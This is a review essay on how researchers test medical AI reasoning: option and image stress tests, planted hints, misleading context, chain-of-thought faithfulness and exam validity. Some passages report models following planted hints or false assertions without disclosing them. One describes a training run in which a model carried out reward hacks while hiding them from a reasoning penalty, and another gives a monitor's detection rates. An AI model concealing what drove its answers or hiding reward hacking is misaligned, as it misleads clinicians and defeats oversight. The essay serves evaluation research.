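To train and test PULSE, Zhao and colleagues had a GPT model label every step. It found factual errors in 26% of steps in the training set, 36% in the MedMCQA test set and 22% in a set of biology questions. These rates combine correct and wrong answers, and the paper does not separate them. But Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 57.0% on the MedMCQA questions and 72.5% on the biology questions, which allows a rough estimate. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, and chains are about equally long whether or not they end correctly, then

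overall error rate = w × rate in wrong answers + (1 − w) × rate in correct answers

If half the steps behind wrong answers contained an error, then about 26% of the steps behind correct answers did too on MedMCQA, and 12% on biology. The steps behind correct answers could be free of errors only if more than 80% of the steps behind wrong answers contained one. That seems too high, since many chains begin by restating the question or defining a term. In the one chain that Zhao and colleagues print in full, which ends in a wrong answer, three of the seven steps are wrong. The reasoning behind this model's correct answers therefore probably contained a fair number of false steps, though a current model would probably make fewer.

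The step labels are least certain in chains that ended in a correct answer. The GPT model had the answer key when it labelled the steps. It was instructed to judge each step independently, but it may still have been more likely to accept steps that led towards the right answer. Two graduate students then reviewed every chain that ended in a wrong answer, but only a sample of about 400 steps from chains that ended in a correct one.

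The students found that more than 95% of the labels in that sample were right. However, most steps behind correct answers are presumably sound, so a labeller can score well by calling nearly everything correct. If 40 of the 400 steps contained an error, the GPT model could miss 19 of them, almost half, and its labels would still be more than 95% accurate.

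## Altering questions to test what an answer depends on

Physicians, model judges and step verifiers all grade what a model writes. Researchers can also change the question and check how the answer changes, without grading the writing. If an answer depends on the medical evidence, the model should no longer reach it when that evidence is removed, should keep it when only the layout changes, and should switch to another option when new evidence favours that option.

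A stress test re-runs a benchmark with altered questions. If the patient's age and the description of the lump are removed from the breast-lump question, a model should do little better than guess. Changing the order of the options should make no difference. If the patient becomes a woman of 70 with a hard, fixed lump and dimpled skin, the answer should change from fibroadenoma to carcinoma. These alterations can expose shortcuts, because a model that relies on one may keep its answer after the evidence is removed, or change it when the cue it relied on is removed.

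### Taking away the picture

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research stress-tested six models that accept images. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint, not the version *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The team first removed the images from 743 questions in the NEJM Image Challenge and 1,141 in a similar quiz from JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association.

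| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with image | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

These results are weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they appear, because the text of a case can contain legitimate clues. A doctor who diagnosed a patient from the history alone would be reasoning well. Clinicians who profiled the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues rated the JAMA questions as mostly solvable from the text, so the small drop there is explained more by the questions than by the models.

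GPT-5 answered two-thirds of the NEJM questions correctly without the images, which supports the earlier explanation of how GPT-4 with Vision could answer correctly while describing images wrongly.

To exclude questions whose text offered legitimate clues, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text of such a question may be only "What is the diagnosis?" followed by five options. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. Without images, it answered 66 questions correctly, compared with about 35 (20%) expected from random guessing, a gap too large to be a sampling accident. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored almost the same.

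GPT-4o had the lowest score without the images, only 3.4%, because it usually declined to answer, which was the most sensible response. The other models guessed, which is understandable because the prompt told them to reply with an option and nothing else. However, their guesses were accurate enough to need an explanation.

### Cues in the options

One answer is that the options themselves contain information. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options, one by one, with options from other questions.

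| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5, text only | GPT-5, with image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Replacing the wrong options made the task easier with the image, since a model given a picture of a rash can quickly rule out a bowel disease. Without the image, GPT-5 fell to exactly chance. Its earlier advantage had come from seeing the right option alongside the original wrong ones.

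This could work in at least two ways. Question writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so the right one may stand out by having the most in common with the others. Or the same set of options may have been in the model's training data, since many of the questions are online. Replacing the options removes both cues, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

In a variant, "Unknown" replaced one wrong option. "Unknown" would have been a reasonable choice without an image, but GPT-5's score against the original answer key rose by 5 points, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini rose by almost 9, as if the models had ruled out "Unknown" and guessed among the rest. The preprint describes this gain as consistent across all models, but its table shows that o3's score fell by 3 points.

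The evidence that models rely on the position of the answer options is weaker. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, GPT-5's accuracy without the images fell 5.7 percentage points, which they attribute to learned position patterns. With the images, its accuracy rose 4.6 points, which they attribute partly to random variation. On 175 questions, those changes amount to ten and eight answers, so random variation could explain both.

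Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, using 23 model configurations and 8,742 items from 15 medical datasets. The models had to answer at once, without written reasoning. Reordering the options changed the accuracy of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, by only 0.6 points, but it changed 6.3% of its individual answers, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out.

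*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) gives an example of such a change, using a MedMCQA anatomy question that asks, in effect, which artery is not a branch of the external carotid. The model correctly chose option B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. After the options were shuffled, that artery became option A, but the model still chose B. Its correct answer to the original question therefore seems to have depended at least partly on the letter.

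### Changing the picture

A model that can guess without an image may still use the image when it has one. To test this, Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that matched a different option. The text stayed the same, but the correct answer changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. (The percentages fit 120 trials, so there were probably three per question.)

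Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it answered according to the new image about half the time. A model that ignored the image would have kept its old answers, which were now wrong, and scored far lower.

The failures also differ in kind. In the nine substitutions the preprint shows as examples, GPT-5 changed its answer to match the new image in five, kept its old answer in two and chose a third option in two. Only the two unchanged answers suggest that it was relying on something other than the image. When it chose a third option, it may just have misread the new image.

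The new images may have been harder, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The images came from an internet search, and a reviewer checked that each matched its label. One was meant to show a cerebral aneurysm, but all five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder, so the image itself is a likely cause of the error. The original questions were also easier than average, since GPT-5 scored 83.3% on them and 66.3% on the full set of 175. Physicians' scores on the new images would show how much of the drop was due to difficulty, but the preprint doesn't include any.

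Yes-or-no questions avoid part of this problem, because they have no third option. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) used 2,548 such questions about chest X-rays and swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite label. One system answered "yes" whatever the image, and another changed its answers in ways that didn't match the labels. Four systems did use the image, but after the swap they still gave about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong. A medical model that received only the text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that received the X-rays.

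Gu and colleagues also combine their tests into a single robustness score, which is hard to interpret. One component penalises a model for losing accuracy when the image is removed, and another penalises it for staying above chance without the image. A model that depends entirely on the image, as it should, loses points on the first component.

### Explanations of images that were never there

The preprint includes an audit of written explanations, in which reviewers found correct answers with false justifications, such as descriptions of features that the image did not contain. They also found reasoning that built on an early misreading instead of correcting it, and orderly steps that contributed nothing to the answer. Gu and colleagues give examples of these flaws but no counts, so the audit does not show how common they are. In some of the examples, GPT-5 first gave only an option and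 explained its choice when asked afterwards.

On about 100 questions from the NEJM quiz and a radiology set, asking models to reason step by step before answering lowered accuracy for all of them except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points.

The models in these tests dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave better. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had with images, and the medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer this way. Lucky guesses inflate these ratios, though. On a five-option test where a model scores 66% with images, random guessing would score 20%, which is 30% of the model's accuracy.

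Asadi and colleagues also asked models about images without supplying any. Every recent model they tested confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to diagnose from nonexistent scans and photographs, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result. Its frequent diagnoses included heart attack and melanoma, so a patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a diagnosis of skin cancer.

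The team also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. The model had learned patterns specific to that benchmark, so the result doesn't mean that the leading models got their scores the same way.

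The small model's descriptions could match an X-ray even though the model had never been given one. This is a problem for anyone who grades rationales, because a physician who finds that a description matches the X-ray would normally conclude that the model had used the image.

To screen out questions that give away their answers, benchmark builders often tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and discard the questions it gets right. This screening would miss some of these questions, because GPT-5.1 without the images did markedly worse when told to guess than when it answered as though the images were there.

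### When the right option disappears

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 text questions from MedQA with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions, and the team kept the 68 for which the new option was clearly right as the test.

*Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes one altered question. A newborn has a foot that turns inward, a condition that usually corrects itself, and the original answer was "Reassurance". With that option removed, a model whose answer depends on the fact that the baby needs no treatment should reject all the other options.

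All six models did worse on the altered questions, even though they were prompted to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54 and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The drops for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were 18, 23 and 25 correct answers, but the paper's text and table differ on which drop belongs to which model.

Many of these questions ask for the most appropriate next step, and a candidate can pick the best of four steps without being sure that the other three are wrong. Choosing "None of the other answers" requires that certainty, so a model that reasons well could still do worse on the altered version. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions because the medicine is the same. Bedi told Dolan that 68 questions from one exam don't give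 the full picture and that other ways of testing reasoning might reveal different strengths.

The extra demand is still relevant to flawed-but-correct answers. On the Spanish residency examination, models sometimes chose the right option but rejected a wrong one for an unsound reason. A model with that fault can do well when the right option is listed, but once that option is removed, it has to rely on its weak reasons for rejecting the others. The drop in accuracy may therefore reflect difficulty ruling out wrong options more than a general lack of reasoning.

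Another possible cause is that the models rarely choose any option that doesn't give a specific answer. Adding "None of the other answers" to unaltered questions, where it would be wrong, would show how often the models choose it in general. Du and colleagues ran a similar test, adding "Abstain" to questions that still had a right answer. Gemma 4 31B chose it for 4.2% of them, although it had originally answered about 20% of the same questions incorrectly.

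Bedi's team tested models in spring 2025 that are now obsolete, but newer models show the same effect. When Du and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the above" in 2,382 questions, 21 of the 23 model configurations they tested lost accuracy.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.6% | 68.4% |
| Baichuan-M3-235B (medical) | 72.1% | 51.1% |

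These models had to answer immediately, and none was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In the earlier study, the two models built for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. A leading model of late 2026 with time to reason would probably lose less than the models in the table.

### Withholding all the options

Nananukul and Kejriwal went further and removed every option. Twelve current models wrote free-text answers to 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set written for exam preparation, and a model judge compared each answer with the answer key. Without the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, from 89.8% to 65.9%, while accuracy fell most for the two MedGemma models, by 38 and 40 percentage points.

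They conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects skill in using the options. That part is probably smaller than the 31-point figure suggests, because some questions make no sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a child's molar, and a model can write many true statements that don't match the answer key. Questions about the best next step may also have more than one acceptable answer. This is less of a problem in MedQA, where long case descriptions narrow down the answer, but mean accuracy there still fell from 88.0% to 59.3%.

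At least one model, Qwen 3.5 9B, also evidently reasoned much less when the options were missing, which could account for part of its 37-point drop. It used its reasoning mode for the multiple-choice questions and processed about 5,700 tokens (short pieces of text) for each one, compared with about 530 without the options. Doctors would presumably lose marks without the options too, but the study has no human comparison to show how many.

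The same study provides the best evidence on contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. If models were answering from memory, they should do better on questions they could reconstruct from the answer options alone. Averaged over the twelve models, accuracy was 88.4% on those questions and 81.0% on the rest.

However, questions that are easier to answer are also easier to reconstruct. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were no more likely than the others to answer it correctly. This leaves little evidence that memory caused the 7-point gap.

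Two further checks weaken the idea that reconstruction shows prior exposure. Model raters classified 107 of 120 successful reconstructions as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge. The researchers also gave each model the first half of a question and asked for the rest. Naming the benchmark made no difference to how closely the models matched the original wording, and near-verbatim completions were very rare. These checks suggest that rote recall accounts for little of the score, but they don't rule out contamination, because a model could remember which answer goes with a certain set of symptoms without remembering the wording.

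### From many questions to a single answer

All these methods estimate how much a score depends on cues, averaged over many questions, but they can't identify which answers depended on a cue. On the 175 questions that need an image, GPT-5 got 66 right without one. If it guessed blindly whenever it had no cue, it got about 39 right from cues and the other 27 by luck. The results don't show which were which, or that GPT-5 used the same cues when it could see the image.

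Gemma 4 31B failed the "None of the above" version of about 30% of the questions it had first answered correctly, close to the 35.5% of correct answers in which physicians found a flaw on the image quiz. But a failure on an altered question does not prove that the original answer was flawed, because a model can reason soundly about the original question and then fail to reject every option on the altered one.

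A model can also pass the altered version without understanding the question. GLiNER2.5-Decide, the least accurate of the 23 configurations on clinical judgement, was one of only two that improved when the right option was removed. A model's confidence doesn't show whether it used the right evidence either. Lotfinia and colleagues found that confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the relevant part of the X-ray than when it didn't.

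Stress tests could still help physicians decide which rationales to read. The correct answers that a model also gives without the image are the most likely to be based on a made-up description of it. For GPT-5, physicians would then read the rationales for at most 66 of its 116 correct answers on the 175 questions.

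## Whether the written reasoning is what produced the answer

A physician who reads a rationale can tell whether it is sound, but not whether the model used it to reach the answer. A model that has memorised an answer can still explain it flawlessly. Another model might answer the breast-lump question by correctly weighing the patient's age and the lump, then add a false sentence about her mother's cancer. That sentence is an error, but removing it wouldn't change the answer. Putting the reasoning before the answer doesn't guarantee that the model used it, because the model may already favour an option when it starts to write.

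### Planting a hint

To test whether a rationale is faithful, an experimenter needs to know something that influenced the answer. The simplest way is to ask a question, then ask it again with a hint towards one option, such as "The correct answer is option B". If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. A rationale that gives only clinical reasons for B omits the hint's influence.

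*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran this experiment on three commercial models with 100 MedQA questions. When the hint pointed to a wrong option, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of its explanations but still followed it about as often as the other two.

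Correct hints are more relevant to the problem of correct answers with flawed reasoning. With these hints, all three models scored 99% or 100%, compared with 86% to 92% on the same questions in another part of the study. Each model therefore probably got about ten answers right because of the hint. A benchmark would count those answers as correct, and a physician might find nothing wrong with the explanations.

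Afolabi and colleagues concede that models trained to follow instructions can be expected to follow an explicit hint. A user who states the answer might well know it. Following the hint is therefore less alarming, but the explanation should still mention it. The researchers used a program to search for set phrases that mentioned the hint, so they may have missed a few subtle mentions.

Models also fail to mention subtler hints in their reasoning. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, asked seven models 1,804 medical questions, each once without a hint and 14 times with one. The seven types of hint included a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline, formatting that highlighted an option, and a reference to the model's own earlier answer. A model judge decided whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

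QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, acknowledged hints up to 84% of the time, while GPT-4o did so only 20% to 30% of the time. Acknowledgement averaged below 10% for hints that referred to an earlier answer or hid the suggestion in structured data. Ji and colleagues' published formula for these rates divides acknowledged switches by all hinted questions, but they can't have used it, because QwQ-32B would then have switched its answer at least 84% of the time for some hints, and it resisted hints better than average. They probably divided by the number of switches instead.

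Ji and colleagues also report that more accurate models tended to score lower on a safety measure that combines resisting hints with acknowledging them. The correlation was −0.53 across seven models, which could easily be due to chance.

### Fabricated evidence and bare assertions

Misleading statements also occur in real medical records, where doctors sometimes copy a wrong diagnosis from note to note until it reads like established history. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared misleading statements that give fabricated evidence for a wrong option with ones that only assert that the option is correct.

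The researchers took 8,627 questions and their fabricated evidence from the benchmark in *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), and wrote a matching assertion for each question. In one question, the fabricated evidence is that new guidelines have cut the minimum duration of mania to five days, which favours a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder. The real minimum is a week. The matching assertion is that the clinical guideline gives option B as the correct answer.

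Each model answered every question in five versions. One version had no added sentence, and the other four had a sentence after the options that gave false evidence, true evidence, a false assertion, or a true assertion. R1-14B (a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1) and gpt-oss-120b show their full chain of thought, while GPT-5.4 shows only its final response. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the wrong option that the false statements supported.

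| Model | Nothing added | False evidence | False assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12% | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5% | 21% | 49% |

The false assertion influenced every model more than the false evidence did. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 78% to 65% with the false evidence and to 44% with the false assertion. Random variation explains little of this. When Linzmayer and Elhadad reran questions that R1-14B had answered correctly, without adding anything, the model chose the targeted wrong option only 5% of the time.

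The gap between the two kinds of statement was widest for GPT-5.4, the most accurate model, and narrowest for R1-14B, the least accurate. This may be because a model with more medical knowledge can recognise that a claim about mania is false, whereas "The correct answer is B" contains no medical claim to check.

The effect of an assertion depended heavily on its stated source. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or discharge note, 53 points more often when it had no source, and only 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. Ji and colleagues had found that guideline-style hints did little, so the effect of citing an authority may depend on the wording or the model.

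### What the responses disclosed

For 1,153 of the questions, all with false statements that named no source, Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether the visible response mentioned the statement. The middle columns of the table show how often it did. The last two columns, calculated from their published figures, show roughly how many of the responses whose answers followed the false statement did not mention it.

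| Model | Mentioned the evidence | Mentioned the assertion | Followed the evidence, no mention | Followed the assertion, no mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 90% | 27% | 1% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46% | 7% | 17% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 13% | 5% | 83% |

Responses that followed fabricated evidence nearly always repeated it, while those that followed an assertion usually didn't mention it. The scoring rules explain part of this difference. Repeating the fabricated claim counted as disclosure even if the model presented it as its own knowledge, but a response to an assertion had to refer to the assertion itself to count.

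The difference still matters to a physician who reads the response. A fabricated claim about the duration of mania appears in the response, where anyone who knows the criteria can spot it. When someone has only asserted an answer, the response usually contains just the model's own arguments for that option and doesn't show that the answer was supplied.

The chains of thought mentioned the false statement much more often, in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of statement. A model could therefore write in its chain of thought that the prompt had named an answer, then omit this from its response. The physicians who audited the image quiz could read only GPT-4 with Vision's response, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still withhold the full chain of thought.

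Linzmayer and Elhadad had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, look for answers steered by something other than the clinical evidence. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of answers to questions with no added statement. When given a description of typical warning signs, it caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's steered answers by reading the model's chain of thought, but only 23% by reading its responses. It caught 19% of GPT-5.4's steered answers by reading that model's responses.

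If 50 of 1,000 answers were steered, a monitor with these rates would catch 39 of them from the chain of thought, or about ten from GPT-5.4's responses, with about 48 false alarms either way. It may catch fewer in practice, because Linzmayer and Elhadad derived the warning signs from the same data they tested the monitor on.

### A wrong answer and a wrong reason together

Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which Jeong, Kim and colleagues gave ten open models a user's wrong answer, a user's faulty rationale, or both, on 1,430 medical questions and 294 mathematics problems. The experiment doesn't measure how the user's answer or rationale changes the model's own rationale.

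In seven of the ten models, the wrong answer and the faulty rationale together lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if the answer alone lowered a model's accuracy by 20 points and the rationale alone by 15, both together might lower it by 25. Because the effects overlap, removing one of them helps less than its separate effect suggests. In this example, removing the answer would recover only 10 points and leave a loss of 15, so the result doesn't support Yesil Science's conclusion that developers need to neutralise only one of the two.

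The models adopted the user's wrong answer 78% of the time when it was a common mistake, and 39% when it was less plausible. Telling the models to verify the reasoning first helped some but made four of the ten worse. Yesil Science attributes this to limited reasoning ability, since a weak model may use the extra steps to justify the user's mistake.

### Deleting or corrupting a step

A hint experiment can show that a rationale left something out, but not whether the steps it contains affected the answer. To test a step, an experimenter can delete or corrupt it and let the model continue. Suppose a model correctly calculates a creatinine clearance of 68 mL/min and recommends the full dose of a drug that needs a lower dose when clearance is below 50. The experimenter changes 68 to 38 and has the model finish. If it still recommends the full dose, the written number may not have affected the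 answer. But the model may also have corrected the error without writing the correction down, so an unchanged answer only suggests that the step had no effect.

Afolabi and colleagues used a variant that works on commercial models. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with a phrase quoted from the question, then repeated the question with one of those phrases blanked out. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that the stated steps often did not produce the answer.

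That interpretation is too strong, because most medical questions contain overlapping evidence. If the 19-year-old's age were removed from the breast-lump question, a doctor would still choose fibroadenoma because the lump is firm and mobile. The doctor would still have been honest in citing both the age and the lump when answering the original question. The test also removes evidence from the question rather than a step from the reasoning.

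Afolabi and colleagues' figures imply that deletions harmed answers more often than they improved them, although the researchers reported the opposite. ChatGPT-5 initially got 92 questions right and eight wrong. Deletions corrected about a third of the eight wrong answers, which is fewer than three, and made about 5% of the 92 right answers wrong, which is nearly five. The researchers compared the two percentages without accounting for the different numbers of questions.

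*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a related method, comparing the facts that change a model's answer with the facts its explanation cites. It reports that on 30 MedQA questions the two matched moderately well for GPT-3.5 and less well for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clinical test results tended to affect the answers strongly, but the explanations gave them very uneven weight.

Linzmayer and Elhadad came closer to testing the reasoning itself. They selected 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had followed a false statement without mentioning it. They cut each chain after every fourth sentence, added the text before each cut to the question with the false statement removed, and had the model finish the response 30 times from each cut. Since the false statement was gone, any bias towards the wrong option had to come from the reasoning already written.

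In chains steered by fabricated evidence, the model typically gave the wrong answer at least half the time once it had the first 35% of the chain. In chains steered by an assertion, it needed the first 72%. The written reasoning had helped to produce the answer, but it was unfaithful because it left out what had shaped it. The higher figure for assertions may mean that the model reasoned normally at first and moved towards the supplied answer near the end. R1-14B may also usually commit to any answer that late, which the experiment could not rule out because it had no comparison with unsteered chains.

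### When training targets the written steps

A step verifier can be used during training to penalise flawed written steps, but the model may then learn to write acceptable steps without changing how it reaches its answers.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of such hacks fell by 61%, but the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

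Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose 26%. If those signs are a fair measure of all hacking, the number of hacks the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty is probably why the model mentioned hacking less often.

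This was one small run that didn't involve medicine or form part of any released model, but the same mechanism could apply to medical training. A model penalized for writing "the referral letter already gives the diagnosis" can avoid the penalty by reassessing the patient or by deleting the sentence, which is easier. If it deletes the sentence, a physician reading the explanation loses the clue that the model copied the diagnosis from the letter.

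Rewarding good steps may be safer than penalising confessions. For example, Mang and colleagues reduced miracle steps by rewarding the whole solution. Some of that drop could have come from the model better presenting answers it had reached in another way. But a complete and valid derivation is correct however the model found the answer, so it is still useful to the reader.

### Checking an explanation on its merits

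The same argument applies to medical explanations. Doctors act on the claims about a patient in a rationale, so those claims can be worth checking even if the rationale did not produce the answer. For example, a doctor can check the claims DeepSeek R1 gave for choosing nitrofurantoin to treat a pregnant woman's bladder infection, such as the resistance result and the safety of each drug in pregnancy. If the claims are true, they justify the prescription even if the model only remembered the question. Experienced doctors also recognise some diagnoses at a glance and work out the reasons afterwards.

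Linzmayer and Elhadad note that some researchers consider a rationale unfaithful if it doesn't mention a hint, while others think the omission is compatible with faithful reasoning. For example, a model might take a hint pointing to option B as a reason to look harder at that option, find real evidence for it and report only the evidence.

When a competent reader fully checks a single recommendation, the soundness of its rationale matters more than its faithfulness. But the reader has to check the rationale against the patient's record as well as confirm each sentence, because an explanation written to defend an answer can be entirely true and still omit the one finding that counts against it. A sound but unfaithful rationale is also a poor guide to how the model will perform on the next patient, because whatever produced the answer may fail there.

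Patients are less able to make these checks. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three commercial models' answers to 30 questions from a public medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences, rating ChatGPT-5's answers the most accurate and complete and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three models about equally well. They also found ChatGPT-5's answers harder to understand when the physicians had rated them more accurate.

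## Whether exam scores predict performance in clinical work

A new doctor's exam score is only part of the evidence that she can practise, because supervisors have also watched her take histories, examine patients and hand over cases on the wards. A language model with the same score has had none of that training or observation. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures the ability it is assumed to measure, and an exam can have it for medical graduates but not for models.

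*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) uses two established frameworks to judge whether exam scores predict performance in clinical work. Messick identified two ways a test can fail to measure an ability properly. It can cover too little of the ability it is meant to measure, as a written exam does when it leaves out history-taking, or its scores can depend on something else, such as having seen the questions before.

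Kane treats the use of an exam score as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. An examiner scores the candidate's answers, uses the score to estimate how she would do on similar questions, infers from that how she would perform at work, and then decides whether to license her. For AI models, there is plenty of evidence about the scores and much less about performance in clinical work.

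### Questions that are hard for people and easy for models

García-Hidalgo and colleagues tested AI models on the 839 valid questions from Spain's January 2026 entrance examinations for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, for a total of 12 configurations. The best configuration answered 94.8% of the questions correctly. On the medical examination, it missed one of 203 questions, while the average candidate scored 65.3%.

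If people and models used the same abilities, they should tend to get the same questions wrong. Across questions, the share of candidates who answered correctly and the share of configurations that did had a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 would mean an identical order of difficulty.

Part of the reason is that all 12 configurations answered 81% of the questions correctly, which leaves little variation to compare. To allow for this, the team simulated models that found the same questions hard as people did but were uniformly more able. The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63 and about 51 questions that most candidates would miss and every configuration would get right. The actual number of such questions was 147.

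The models may simply remember obscure facts that candidates forget, so this doesn't show that they reasoned badly. But it does make their correct answers weaker evidence of what else they can do. People usually need long study and practice to answer the hardest questions, so examiners infer wider ability from their correct answers. A model may find the same questions easy for other reasons.

The study also included an exploratory audit of 238 explanations that GPT-5.2 gave for correct answers. The judge, a Claude Opus model, found a false statement in only two of them. It labelled 220 explanations "faithful", 15 partly faithful, two unfaithful and one unverifiable. These results look far better than those from the image quiz, where physicians found a flaw in 35.5% of correct answers.

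Some of the improvement is probably real, since GPT-5.2 is a much newer model, but the audit is weak evidence of how much. No clinician checked the labels, and a second Claude judge agreed only moderately with the first about faithfulness (a kappa of 0.42), which can't be established from the text alone. The questions also differed. The judge classified 59% of the explanations as factual recall, and an answer that needs only one remembered fact has few steps that could be wrong.

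### Questions from doctors at work

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper, Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues compared three general-purpose models with two AI tools built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. They tested them on 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench items and 100 queries that clinicians had typed into a hospital's own GPT system during routine care. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the MedQA and HealthBench scores, and the journal's *Peer Review File* gives the ratings for the clinicians' queries.

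| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations. The model replies to the last message in each, and a grader checks the reply against criteria written by physicians. For the clinicians' queries, 12 physicians rated the responses without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians rated each response for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

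The five systems ranked in the same order on the clinicians' queries as on MedQA, so the exam scores gave some indication of performance on this kind of work. But a larger gap on MedQA did not mean a larger gap on the queries. Gemini beat Claude by 36 questions on MedQA but by only 0.10 points on the queries, while Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions on MedQA and by 0.28 points on the queries. The only significant differences on the queries were between the general models and the other systems, which included Google's AI search summaries.

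The first version of the paper did not include the clinicians' queries. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only grader, and that another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The reviewer also pointed out that the models might have trained on both public benchmarks, that no physician had rated the responses, and that nobody had analysed harm.

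Vishwanath and colleagues added the queries and replaced the single grader with a panel of the same three general models they were testing. The reviewer still found this somewhat circular and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence. The researchers also had to query the clinical tools through a web browser, where hidden instructions and length limits may have affected the responses.

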